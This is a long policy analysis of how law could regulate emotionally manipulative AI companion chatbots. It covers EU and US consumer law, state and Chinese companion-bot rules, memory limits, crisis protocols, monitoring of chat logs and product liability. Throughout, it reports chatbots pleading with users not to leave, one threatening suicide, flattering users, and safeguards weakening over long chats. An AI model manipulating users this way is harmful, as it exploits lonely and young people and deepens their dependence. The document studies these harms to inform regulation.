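EU consumer law is easier for a regulator to use in several respects. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. According to the European Commission, nobody has to prove that a consumer's behaviour actually changed, and there is no threshold of significant harm. Even accurate information can be misleading if the trader presents it in a way that distorts the decision. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive counts continuing to use a service, such as by scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision. The man's 80 small decisions to stay, which are too minor for the AI Act, could therefore be enough under the directive.

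The weak point is the average-consumer standard. EU law assumes that this consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, and such a person might well ignore a chatbot's pleas. The EU's Court of Justice softened the standard in November 2024, when it held in *Compass Banca* that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions. The directive has a separate standard for groups that are foreseeably vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the Commission treats that list as open-ended. A regulator could argue that lonely people are the obvious customers for a companion app and judge the pleas by their effect on an average lonely user. BEUC and the Sciences Po clinic, however, call the directive's approach outdated for digital products. The directive also covers only dealings between traders and consumers, so it would not apply to a chatbot that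 a city council provides free to isolated residents.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something that matters to their decisions. As in the EU, the FTC can judge a practice from the viewpoint of the group it targets. A companion app's message "I'll be miserable without you" is false if the software feels nothing, but a reasonable adult who has read that the companion is an AI may not believe it. The test is easier to meet when a company advertises its app as a cure for loneliness without evidence.

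A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test does not require a manipulative technique, so the regulator could skip the argument about what counts as one. But under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, and the company would say that the man could have closed the app. A central issue in the case would be the open question of whether a user who depends on the app can reasonably avoid it.

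### Proposals that would change what has to be proved

In the doctoral thesis *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, Boine (2025) argues that the EU's manipulation ban misses many manipulative practices because it rests on mistaken ideas about human rationality and free will. The man's case supports this to some extent. The test under the ban is whether he could make an informed decision, and he was well informed. He knew what the companion was, how late it was and when he had to get up.

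A process standard would avoid the question by banning particular methods of influence, whatever their effect on a given person. Akbulut and colleagues drew a similar distinction between how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how far people change as a result. Consumer law already contains such bans. The directive's list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances includes telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be at risk if the consumer doesn't buy, and no authority has to prove that anybody gave in to this appeal. The rule would not cover a chatbot message pleading with a user to stay ten more minutes, but the appeal to pity is much the same.

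The newest bans in Article 5, on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, take a similar approach. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a provider whose system has another purpose still breaks them if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists possible safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Under a rule like this, the regulator in the companion case would count the pleas and ask what the company had done to prevent them. The company could hardly say that prevention was impossible, because De Freitas and colleagues' audit found no pleas from one of the apps.

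The main objection is that manipulation is much harder to recognise than a sexual image. A list of banned methods would catch a jealous partner in a role-play the user requested, but miss a year of friendly questions that kept someone from going out. In Google DeepMind's study, manipulative cues also poorly predicted whether people changed their minds. This is a good reason not to rely on process rules alone, but a weak reason not to ban the few methods anyone can recognise, which probably include pleading with a user who is trying to leave. The EU's proposed KIDS Act takes a middle course for minors. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) reports that the Act targets design features "likely to create emotional dependencies", so a provider would still have to predict an outcome.

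A duty of loyalty is broader. The American law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed that companies should owe loyalty to the people who entrust them with their data, and should not design products that work against those people's interests. This is attractive for adaptive systems because nobody has to list the forbidden behaviour in advance. A regulator could ask why a company trained its companion to lengthen conversations when its own data showed users staying up past midnight. Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known objection in 2019, against a related proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries, like doctors and lawyers. A company's managers already owe duties to its shareholders, and if the company earns more the longer people stay, the two loyalties routinely conflict. A court would also have to decide what is in a user's interest, which may be hard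 if the user says the companion was the best part of his evening.

The third proposal keeps the existing elements and changes who has to prove them. BEUC and the Sciences Po clinic want the EU to ease the burden of proof for people harmed by AI and to make psychological damage a ground for compensation. In a strong version, once the man had shown the pleas and his decline, the company would have to prove that the pleas did not cause the decline. A fair argument for this is that the company holds the logs and training records and is the only party that could run the experiment.

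But the company may be no more able to prove its case than he is. Telling a 2% rate of depression from a 3% rate takes thousands of users, and even a good trial would provide little evidence about one particular man. A small provider might decide it was safest to turn lonely people away. A narrower rule could presume causation only if the company trained its system to keep people talking and never checked what this did to them. Large providers could easily afford such a check, and the rule would give them a reason to run it.

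## Rules on how chatbots may form relationships

Since 2025 lawmakers have increasingly regulated the features that make a chatbot feel like a companion, such as its memory, displays of emotion and reaction to a goodbye. Regulators can check many of these features without proving harm, whereas to enforce a ban on manipulation they have to show what a chatbot did to people. Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). China has national rules, and the European Commission has proposed the KIDS Act.

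| Law or proposal | Whom it protects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty in the EU AI Act | All users | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| State laws in New York (2025), California (SB 243) and Hawaii | All users, with extra rules for minors except in New York | In force |
| State laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington | All users, with extra rules for minors except in Rhode Island | Take effect in 2027 |
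| China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services | All users, with extra rules for minors | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| New York's S9051B | Under-18s | Signed on 28 October 2026 |
| EU KIDS Act | Minors | Proposed on 17 September 2026 |

The strictest of these rules protect only minors, so they would leave the payroll clerk's assistant much as it is.

### Disclosure and break reminders

All twelve state laws require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Article 50 of the EU AI Act does too, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Article 50 requires the notice by the first interaction, so a single message on the first day could be enough for the clerk's whole relationship with his assistant. Some states require repeated notices, and Washington's law requires providers to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to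 be human, whoever the user is.

Most users already know what New York's recurring reminder tells them, that the program has no human emotions. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) describes a survey of 1,009 UK teenagers who use AI companions, in which 77% knew that AI cannot feel. The reminder might inform the rest, but knowledge doesn't prevent attachment. The woman whose Character.AI companion threatened to kill itself was frightened even though she knew it was not a person. Disclosure is worth requiring because it is inexpensive and corrects a false belief held by a minority, but it probably does little to reduce dependence.

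Break reminders can be too far apart to reach regular users. California's SB 243 requires one every three hours for minors, and *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), suggests one every two hours for all users. Goutbeek's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (2026) reports that the average Character.AI user spends 93 minutes a day in conversation. Someone who used the app for that long every day would never see either reminder. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial became attached with only five to ten minutes of use a day.

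Some young users do seem to want help with stopping. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, reports on a YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds. Among those who used generative AI, 92% said they spent more time than they would like on at least one such tool. A reminder at a bedtime the user had chosen would reach more of them than one after three hours. JCOTS calls the policy solutions now available "untested", which applies to reminders at any interval.

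### Simulated emotion and flattery

New York's S9051B goes furthest in regulating how a chatbot talks. According to Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026), it restricts twelve categories of features for under-18s, including replies that suggest the system has human emotions, imply a personal relationship, flatter the user or present the system's own opinions. It also restricts unprompted questions about feelings, so a chatbot that asked a 17-year-old "Did you sleep any better?" would probably break the law.

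The KIDS Act would judge a simulated relationship by whether it is likely to make a minor dependent. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. China forbids providers from inducing emotional dependence in anyone and bans virtual relatives and partners for minors.

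An inspector could apply the New York rule to a single transcript, whereas applying the EU rule requires predicting the effects of months of conversation. But the New York rule can also prohibit harmless kindness. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot telling a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that", which might simply be encouraging but might also count as unlawful flattery.

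The New York law also covers behaviour "at any point" in an interaction, so one stray reply might be a violation, and no provider can rule one out. Even the least sycophantic of the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately 0.18% of the time. At that rate, a chatbot that answered a million messages a day from minors would produce 1,800 such replies. The real figure would be lower, because the researchers wrote their test messages to invite agreement, but it would not be zero. California's newer law, SB 1119, instead requires "reasonable measures", risk assessments and independent audits. Companies can comply with that, but they can also use a good process to defend bad results. A published limit on the rate of such replies, with a duty to fix any model that exceeds it, would suit the technology better than either law.

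There is fairly good evidence that rules on tone would reduce attachment, since warmth increased it in Kirk and colleagues' trial. But warmth had no significant effect on participants' emotional or social health, so it is less clear that the rules would benefit minors. The case against flattery is somewhat stronger. JCOTS cites a 3,000-person experiment in which people who talked to a sycophantic AI found later conversations with humans harder and were less satisfied with their social lives.

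### The dispute over memory

Stored conversations can deepen a user's attachment to a chatbot but can also reveal that the user is in danger. Article 14 of the KIDS Act would by default stop a chatbot from drawing on a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. According to Roeingh, the reason given in the preamble is that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time.

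New York's rule covers less information. It restricts the use of anything a minor disclosed about health, well-being or personal matters more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session, but it does not ban storing that information. A benign reason for using the information does not by itself make the use lawful. The two rules would probably treat a 15-year-old's disclosures as follows.

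| What the user said yesterday | KIDS Act proposal | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| She finds fractions hard | Chatbot may not use it by default | Chatbot may use it |
| She quarrelled with a friend | Chatbot may not use it by default | Chatbot may not use it |
| She is allergic to peanuts | Chatbot may use it if safety requires | Chatbot may be unable to use it |
| She does not want to live | Chatbot may use it if safety requires | Chatbot may be unable to use it |

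The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may not be allowed to warn her. The fractions example shows a drawback of the European approach, because a tutor that forgets what a pupil struggles with teaches less well.

In the last and hardest case, the girl says on Tuesday night that she does not want to live, and on Wednesday asks for help with a goodbye letter to her best friend. On its own, Wednesday's request looks like it comes from someone changing schools. The KIDS Act's exception would let the chatbot use what she said on Tuesday, but the software would have to check that conversation to find out that it matters. To rely on the exception, a provider would therefore have to keep minors' conversations, or screen them all and keep a record of the worrying ones, even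 though the rule is meant to limit the build-up of sensitive information.

A separate safety record might solve most of this. The software would record that the girl had talked about suicide, and a safety check would use that record before each reply. The part of the system that chats with her about music would never receive it. The record would contain errors, for instance when somebody quotes a song lyric, and providers would need rules on how long to keep it. It would still provide most of the protection that memory offers, without letting the chatbot act like a friend who remembers everything.

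Limiting a chatbot's memory would probably not reduce attachment much, since memory mattered far less than warmth in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial with adults. Sycophancy is a better-supported reason to limit memory, because user profiles increased it in every model that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested. That reason applies equally to adults, but both rules cover only users under 18.

Both rules are also unclear in places. New York's law does not define a session. A teenager who never opened a new chat could keep months of confidences in a single conversation. New York's twelve-hour limit would cover them, but the KIDS Act might not, depending on what counts as an earlier interaction. The words "by default" suggest that someone could switch memory back on, and the rule would be much weaker if the child could do so. JCOTS would give this choice to parents.

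### Leaving a chat and responding to a crisis

Rules against obstacles to leaving have better evidence, because De Freitas and colleagues showed that manipulative farewells delay people who are trying to leave and that an app can do without them. JCOTS recommends a right to "friction-free exit" for all users, so that ending a chat or deleting an account could not be harder than staying. Most of the state laws require reasonable measures to protect minors from manipulative engagement techniques, such as points and rewards. The KIDS Act also covers how a conversation starts. A chatbot inside a social network, video platform or game could not switch itself on or appear prominently, and minors would have to be able to opt out easily.

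An exit rule needs an exception for emergencies. Research that Goutbeek cites found that GPT-5 suggested a follow-up in 99% of cases when users reported mental distress. This might be a habit that prolongs conversations, but it would be worse for a chatbot to end the conversation when the user is in danger.

All twelve state laws require a protocol that detects talk of suicide or self-harm and refers the user to crisis services. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon add steps for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon requires these steps to follow "clinical best practices", and Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts.

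The best evidence for these duties comes from a study, described by JCOTS, that tested 25 chatbots with simulated adolescents in crisis. General assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, while companion chatbots did so 22.2% of the time. General assistants referred the user to a specific service in 73.3% of cases, compared with 11.1% for companion chatbots. A legal duty could therefore bring companion chatbots up to a standard that general assistants nearly meet already. Because the adolescents were simulated, the study cannot show whether a teenager would call a phone number the chatbot provided, or whether the call would help.

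Protocols also have to work late in a conversation. When researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds, ChatGPT's safeguards weakened over time, and the most dangerous reply came after 65 minutes. A provider that tests its protocol only on opening messages would miss this weakening.

### Age checks

Rules for minors protect them only if the provider knows which users are minors. Under most of the state laws, the extra duties begin once the provider knows, or has grounds to know, that a user is under 18. Colorado and Georgia require commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, though Georgia does so only where this is proportionate to the risk of access to sexual content. According to Brinsa, S9051B instead requires providers to give every user the child's version until they have established that the user is an adult. A bill before the U.S. Senate (2026)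 would require everyone who uses a companion chatbot to open an account and go through an age check.

The KIDS Act treats chatbots more leniently than social media. Children under 13 could not hold accounts on social networks that present certain risks, and those aged 13 and 14 would need supervised accounts. But children under 13 could use a chatbot if a parent allowed it through parental controls. In November 2025, the European Parliament had called for stricter limits on AI companions, with a minimum age of 16, or 13 with parental consent, according to *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*.

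Galissaire doubts that parents can carry this responsibility, and the French survey supports her view. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general AI tools at least weekly, but their parents put the figure at only 26%. Only 32% of parents felt well enough supported to help their children with AI. Providers' own age limits have not worked well either, since 16% of the same age group regularly used AI companions, most of which exclude under-13s. Stricter checks would help, but JCOTS notes that users can get around many of them. Adults might also have to show identification to a company before confiding in its product.

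### Which systems the rules cover

Many laws apply to "companions", but most people who use AI for companionship use other products. In the UK survey of teenagers, 78% named ChatGPT as their companion. JCOTS cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship. JCOTS also describes a six-month study of "relational drift", in which people who had started with practical tasks moved on to intimate conversation, much as the clerk did.

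Drafters have defined companion chatbots in several ways. One bill from the U.S. Congress covers chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship or emotional interaction. A provider could avoid this definition by describing its product as a writing tool. A bill text from the Senate Judiciary Committee instead defines companions by what they do, such as persistently suggesting affection for the user. This definition is harder to avoid, but a provider might learn that its assistant qualifies only after reading users' conversations. Five state laws avoid this problem by covering any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", and S9051B can also cover general assistants. The KIDS Act defines companions and general chatbots separately but gives them the same duties.

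Virginia's commission concluded that the distinction between companion chatbots and general assistants is not meaningful for policy because the risks come from the underlying technology and from design features that all chatbots share. This is largely right about attachment but less convincing about crises, where the commission's own evidence shows companions doing far worse than general assistants.

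The industry objects that broad definitions cover too many products. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, warns that S9051B could force companies to restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants. This warning is much stronger against the rules on memory and unprompted remarks, which a good tutor would often break, than against a ban on claiming to miss the user, which a coding assistant could follow without losing anything. JCOTS suggests exempting products that lack the risky features, such as chatbots that keep no memory between conversations, instead of exempting whole types of business. This seems better because it gives providers a reason to remove features they do not need.

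### When attachment becomes dependence

The KIDS Act does not ban attachment, but it gives little guidance on when attachment becomes dependence. Roeingh places the grey area at the point where regular use becomes reliance. Warning signs would include a chatbot that acts upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. The same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old quite differently.

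These signs are useful because a tester can look for them in the chatbot. Dependence in a particular user is harder to spot, since a provider can see that a boy chats until one in the morning but not whether he has stopped seeing his friends. Users' own sense of overuse is also an imperfect guide. In the French survey, 59% of those who used AI companions felt they spent too long on them, but so did 45% of those who used general assistants, and Galissaire warns against treating either figure as a measure of addiction.

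Legislation from two US House Democrats, reported by Whitford (2026), would make developers regularly assess the risk that their products foster emotional dependence. One of the Virginia bills would have required systems that identify when a particular user is becoming dependent. Developers can assess a product with trials and surveys, but to identify a dependent user, the provider would have to monitor that person's conversations for months, creating the kind of record that the memory rules are meant to prevent. For minors, lawmakers can't strictly limit both dependence and memory without something like the separate safety record.

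The KIDS Act requires a risk assessment before release and monitoring afterwards, although the smallest companies would be exempt from the monitoring. Roeingh also points out that Article 14 does not expressly cover training, even though training can produce the agreeable, empathic manner that the Act is meant to address.

### What happened in China

Five Chinese state agencies issued the Interim Measures on 10 April 2026, and providers had until 15 July to comply. Several large providers removed or restricted characters users had created. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the reaction on RedNote, a Chinese social network, through 89 posts and about 3,400 comments and replies.

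Some people tried to save what they could of a companion by exporting their conversations and rebuilding it on another service, where they tested whether it remembered their shared past. Others tried to run one on their own computers, but many lacked the necessary equipment and skills. One user who was advised to do this replied that they did not own a computer. Strangers shared tools and instructions to help each other.

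Even with a complete record, users often could not recreate their companion. Some rebuilt companions had the right name and history but a different manner, and one user described the move as losing a lover for a second time. Other users felt that their companion had returned. The character, the underlying model and the memories all seemed to matter, to degrees that varied from person to person. A right to export one's data is therefore useful but does not preserve the relationship.

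The Measures include duties on data copying, notice of termination and appeals, but providers' arrangements varied. Users reported that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao shut down its characters without an export option, while another chatbot, Qianwen, let people save their conversations. Another ByteDance app, Maoxiang, still offered characters, so some users suspected that the company was using the law as an excuse to move them to that app. Others replied that the two apps had different safeguards and purposes. Yuan and colleagues do not claim that the Measures required any particular shutdown.

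The study shows what the losses were like, but not how common they were, since people who lost nothing had little reason to post. It is weakest on how users coped later, because 14 of the 34 posts sampled from after the shutdown had disappeared before the researchers could collect the discussion.

Earlier withdrawals outside China provoked similar distress. In 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play after the Italian data protection authority took action against the company, and users described something like mourning. Replika later reversed the decision. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o within days of retiring it, after users who had grown attached to it protested. Goutbeek points out that such attachment is a form of lock-in, which gives companies a commercial reason to encourage it. It could also help them resist regulation, because the most attached users will often be the first to defend the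 product.

Grief at losing an AI companion proves that people were attached, but not that the relationship was good for them. Still, a rule that suddenly removes a companion can harm the people it is meant to protect. Chinese users asked for longer notice, complete exports, read-only access to old conversations and help moving to another service. Lawmakers could also apply new limits to new users first and phase them in for existing ones, but people who are already dependent would then wait longest for protection.

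### Autonomy, free speech and loneliness

Many of the Chinese users accepted regulation in principle but objected to the same rules applying to adults and children, or to casual users and people in a relationship of several years. Some would have accepted identity checks or a fee to keep their companions. Their argument is strongest against rules that remove a feature from competent adults who want it, and weaker against defaults that adults can change. JCOTS recommends that chatbots not flatter users or act romantically towards them by default, but that adults with accounts be able to change these settings.

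In the United States, opponents also invoke the First Amendment. They can argue that a chatbot's replies are protected speech, or that users have a right to receive them regardless of their source. JCOTS considers it too early to say whether anyone will challenge the state laws on these grounds. S9051B looks more vulnerable to such a challenge than most because it restricts opinions and compliments. Rules that require a chatbot to let people leave or to say that it is a machine limit much less of what it can express.

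One argument for allowing emotional conversation with AI is that some lonely people have nobody else. Chinese users wrote that taking AI away would leave them with even less support. Goutbeek cites clinical trials in which specialised therapy chatbots reduced depression, anxiety and eating disorder symptoms compared with a waiting list. The benefit may not last, though. In one study of therapy chatbots cited by JCOTS, symptoms had improved after two months, but the gain was negligible by three months. These results are a good reason not to ban emotional conversation with AI altogether, but they do little to justify flattery or pleading, which nobody has shown to be necessary for the benefit.

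### The Digital Fairness Act

For adults in the EU, new rules would most likely come from the Digital Fairness Act, a planned law against deceptive and addictive design. The Commission's draft was due in December 2026, and Parliament was expected to work on it through 2027, according to Telos' *Protecting children's minds*. On that timetable, the law is unlikely to bind any provider before 2028.

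Goutbeek wants the Act to impose a duty of care on AI systems in emotionally sensitive settings, with specific obligations on harmful design. Goutbeek also wants it to support independent ratings of chatbots, modelled on Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and publishes the results. The KIDS Act would do neither for adults. Ratings would suit products that change often, provided testers repeated them after major updates. Goutbeek sees a legal obstacle to the research behind the ratings, because a clinical study of a chatbot's effects would make the chatbot a medical device under EU law.

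The remaining proposal is to restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. It has some urgency because OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would add advertisements to the free version of ChatGPT. But a provider would have to work out which users want emotional support. The clerk asks about overtime formulas and about his brother in the same conversation, so a restriction that depended on the topic would switch on and off several times in an evening.

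## Monitoring and liability after release

A product can meet the rules at release and still cause harm that appears only once people use it. Product law therefore requires some providers to watch for harm and report it, and lets injured people claim compensation. Both methods work best when something goes wrong on a particular day. In the payroll clerk's case, the harm can't be traced to any one day of the twelve weeks, and only he and the provider can read the conversations that show what happened to him.

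### Who has to monitor and report

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 if someone has died. The European Commission wants these reports to reveal risks early. But both duties apply only to high-risk systems, so they will have little effect before December 2027, and even then they will not cover most companion chatbots and general assistants.

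The model underneath a chatbot may still come under a reporting duty. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must report serious incidents too, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines. Providers have 10 days after a death if they know or reasonably suspect that the model was a cause, and 15 days after serious harm to someone's mental or physical health. If a ChatGPT user in Lyon died after months of dark conversations, OpenAI would probably have to report the death once it suspected a link, but the maker of a small companion app running on a modest open model would not.

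Each of these deadlines starts only when a triggering event occurs. DLA Piper (2025) points out that many terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined. The definition does cover indirect harm, which helps because a chatbot can contribute to an illness without being its immediate cause. But the examples in the Commission's draft guidance, as the law firm Hunton summarises them, are misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. Most of these are malfunctions, and the clerk's assistant is not malfunctioning. If the clerk became depressed in the fourth month, the provider would find out only if he mentioned it, and his doctor would have no reason to report a writing tool to anyone.

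EU law on medical devices offers a partial answer by requiring manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents, even if no single incident would need a report. A similar rule for chatbots could require a provider to tell the regulator when the share of users who seem unable to manage without the system rises from one quarter to the next. This would work much better for slow harm than a 15-day reporting deadline, if the provider can measure that share.

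### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in their logs

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis or of emotional reliance, which means depending on the chatbot instead of real-world support. The last column below applies the percentages reported by The Star (2025) to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
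|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Dependence persists by definition, so a weekly count of users who show emotional reliance cannot measure it. The published figure of 0.15% is consistent with two cases that call for different responses. If the same people showed reliance every week, 0.15% of users would be in serious difficulty all year. If a different group did so each week, nearly 8% of users would show reliance at some point in the year, but hardly any would be dependent.

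OpenAI released the estimates alongside an update to ChatGPT's default model. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts and reports a 65 to 80% reduction in unsatisfactory replies. On OpenAI's test for emotional reliance, the model's score rose from 0.507 in August to 0.976 in October, according to the company's addendum to the model's safety report. OpenAI warns in the addendum that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use. The scores also measure only the model's replies, so they don't show whether any of the 1.2 million people came to rely on it less.

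In August 2025 OpenAI listed long conversations among the areas where its safeguards needed strengthening. It has since tested "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over time, which it calls "a difficult, long-term challenge". These summaries seem close to the separate safety record that would let a chatbot remember a suicidal remark but not everything else. So far the work covers self-harm and harm to others, so it would not detect the clerk's case.

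Anthropic has published much more about its method. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort someone's picture of reality, replace their own moral judgement, or lead them to act against their values. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from none to severe, and software grouped and summarised the results so that no researcher had to read a private chat. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

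The most common type of severe potential was for distorting reality, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. The rates depended heavily on the subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

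The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had acted against their values, for instance by sending a partner a message that Claude had drafted, which they regretted at once. A typical comment was "It wasn't me." Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as a lower bound, because a person who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

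Users can't be relied on to report this kind of harm. Most of those who had adopted a distorted belief still held it, and conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up ratings than average. A provider that waited for complaints would therefore miss many cases, and training on ratings might produce more of them. Moderate and severe potential also seemed to become more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of user who leaves a rating may have changed.

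The study's main weakness, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, is that they assessed each conversation separately. Their scale rates an occasional question like "should I send this now?" as mild and a regular pattern of asking "what should I do" as moderate. The clerk asks one such question a night in a fresh conversation, so the study's method could rate him as mild eighty times without detecting the pattern.

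### Why most flags would be wrong

To help dependent users rather than just count them, a provider would need software to identify them. Suppose 0.15% of users are dependent, and a detector catches 95% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). The two accuracy figures are invented, and probably generous for something as vague as dependence. Among a million users, the detector would flag 1,425 of the 1,500 who are dependent and wrongly flag 9,985 others.

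| | Affected | Not affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The share of flags that are correct is

1,425 / 11,410 ≈ 12.5%

or one in eight. Although the detector rarely makes mistakes about any one person, unaffected users outnumber affected ones by 666 to one, so even a 1% error rate among them swamps the real cases. With 800 million users, it would wrongly flag about eight million people a week. For half the flags to be right, the specificity would have to reach about 99.86%.

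A provider could make more of its flags correct by searching where the problem is concentrated. If 8% of the people in some group were affected, about nine in ten of the same detector's flags would be correct. The provider could also require a flag in two separate weeks, which would make 93% of flags correct if the errors were independent. But some errors would recur, because a novelist who drafts a lonely character's messages would trigger the detector every week. Both methods would also reduce privacy, because the provider would have to focus on people's most personal conversations or keep a record of who seemed needy from one week to the next.

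The same arithmetic makes the counts less reliable. A provider that knows its detector's error rates can correct for false alarms and estimate how many users are affected. But if it assumes a specificity of 99% and the true figure is 98.9%, its corrected estimate would be 0.26% instead of 0.15%. A rule requiring providers to report rising trends would therefore have to make them keep the same detector or rerun the new one on old data, because a change of detector could otherwise create an apparent rise or hide a real one.

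The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows the flag. If the assistant only stops ending its messages with a question, the seven people flagged by mistake lose very little. Telling a parent or an employer would do them serious harm. This is a good reason to use such detectors to adjust the system's behaviour, and to require a trained person to review a case before anyone outside the conversation hears of it.

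### Privacy and access for outside researchers

Having people review conversations creates its own problems. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action complaining that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. People confide in these systems partly because they believe nobody is listening. If users learned of the monitoring and disliked it, those most in need of help might be the first to say less. Anthropic avoids much of this by having software read the conversations and showing people only summaries of large groups of them. This is enough for a regulator that wants totals, but it cannot help any particular user.

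At present the provider chooses what to measure, grades itself and decides whether to publish. OpenAI counts users per week and Anthropic counts conversations, under different definitions, so their figures don't show which assistant's users are worse off. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts and rating scales so that other companies can run the same analysis. A regulator could require every large provider to run it on a random sample of conversations each quarter, and have an outside auditor check the ratings against conversations from users who had agreed to take part.

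Outside researchers could do even more with long conversation histories. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, and lawmakers could extend that right to widely used assistants. Researchers could also ask users directly for their histories, as Jain and colleagues did with 38 students. Volunteers differ from other users, but they can also tell researchers things that logs don't record, such as whether they ever called their brother.

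Lawsuits can sometimes give lawyers access to chat logs that researchers cannot see. In one case, a woman sued OpenAI over threats from a former partner who used ChatGPT, and a judge ordered the company to give her lawyers copies of his chat logs within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Much of what the public learns about long conversations may come from individual lawsuits over extreme cases like this one.

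### Product liability in American courts

In most US states, a company that makes a defective product has to compensate people injured by it, even if the company was not careless. A product has a design defect if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm at acceptable cost. A company fails to warn if it knew or should have known of a risk and did not tell users. Under either theory, the injured person also has to prove that the defect or the missing warning caused the injury.

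The first major test of liability for chatbots was Garcia v. Character Technologies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to the app's characters. In her complaint, Garcia criticised the app's human-like design and lack of proper age checks, and argued that the company should have warned of the danger to children.

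In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed, including the claims against Google. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction works for a missing age check but is harder to apply to an adaptive system, because warmth or agreement is part of the design but reaches the user only as words. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the boy's death.

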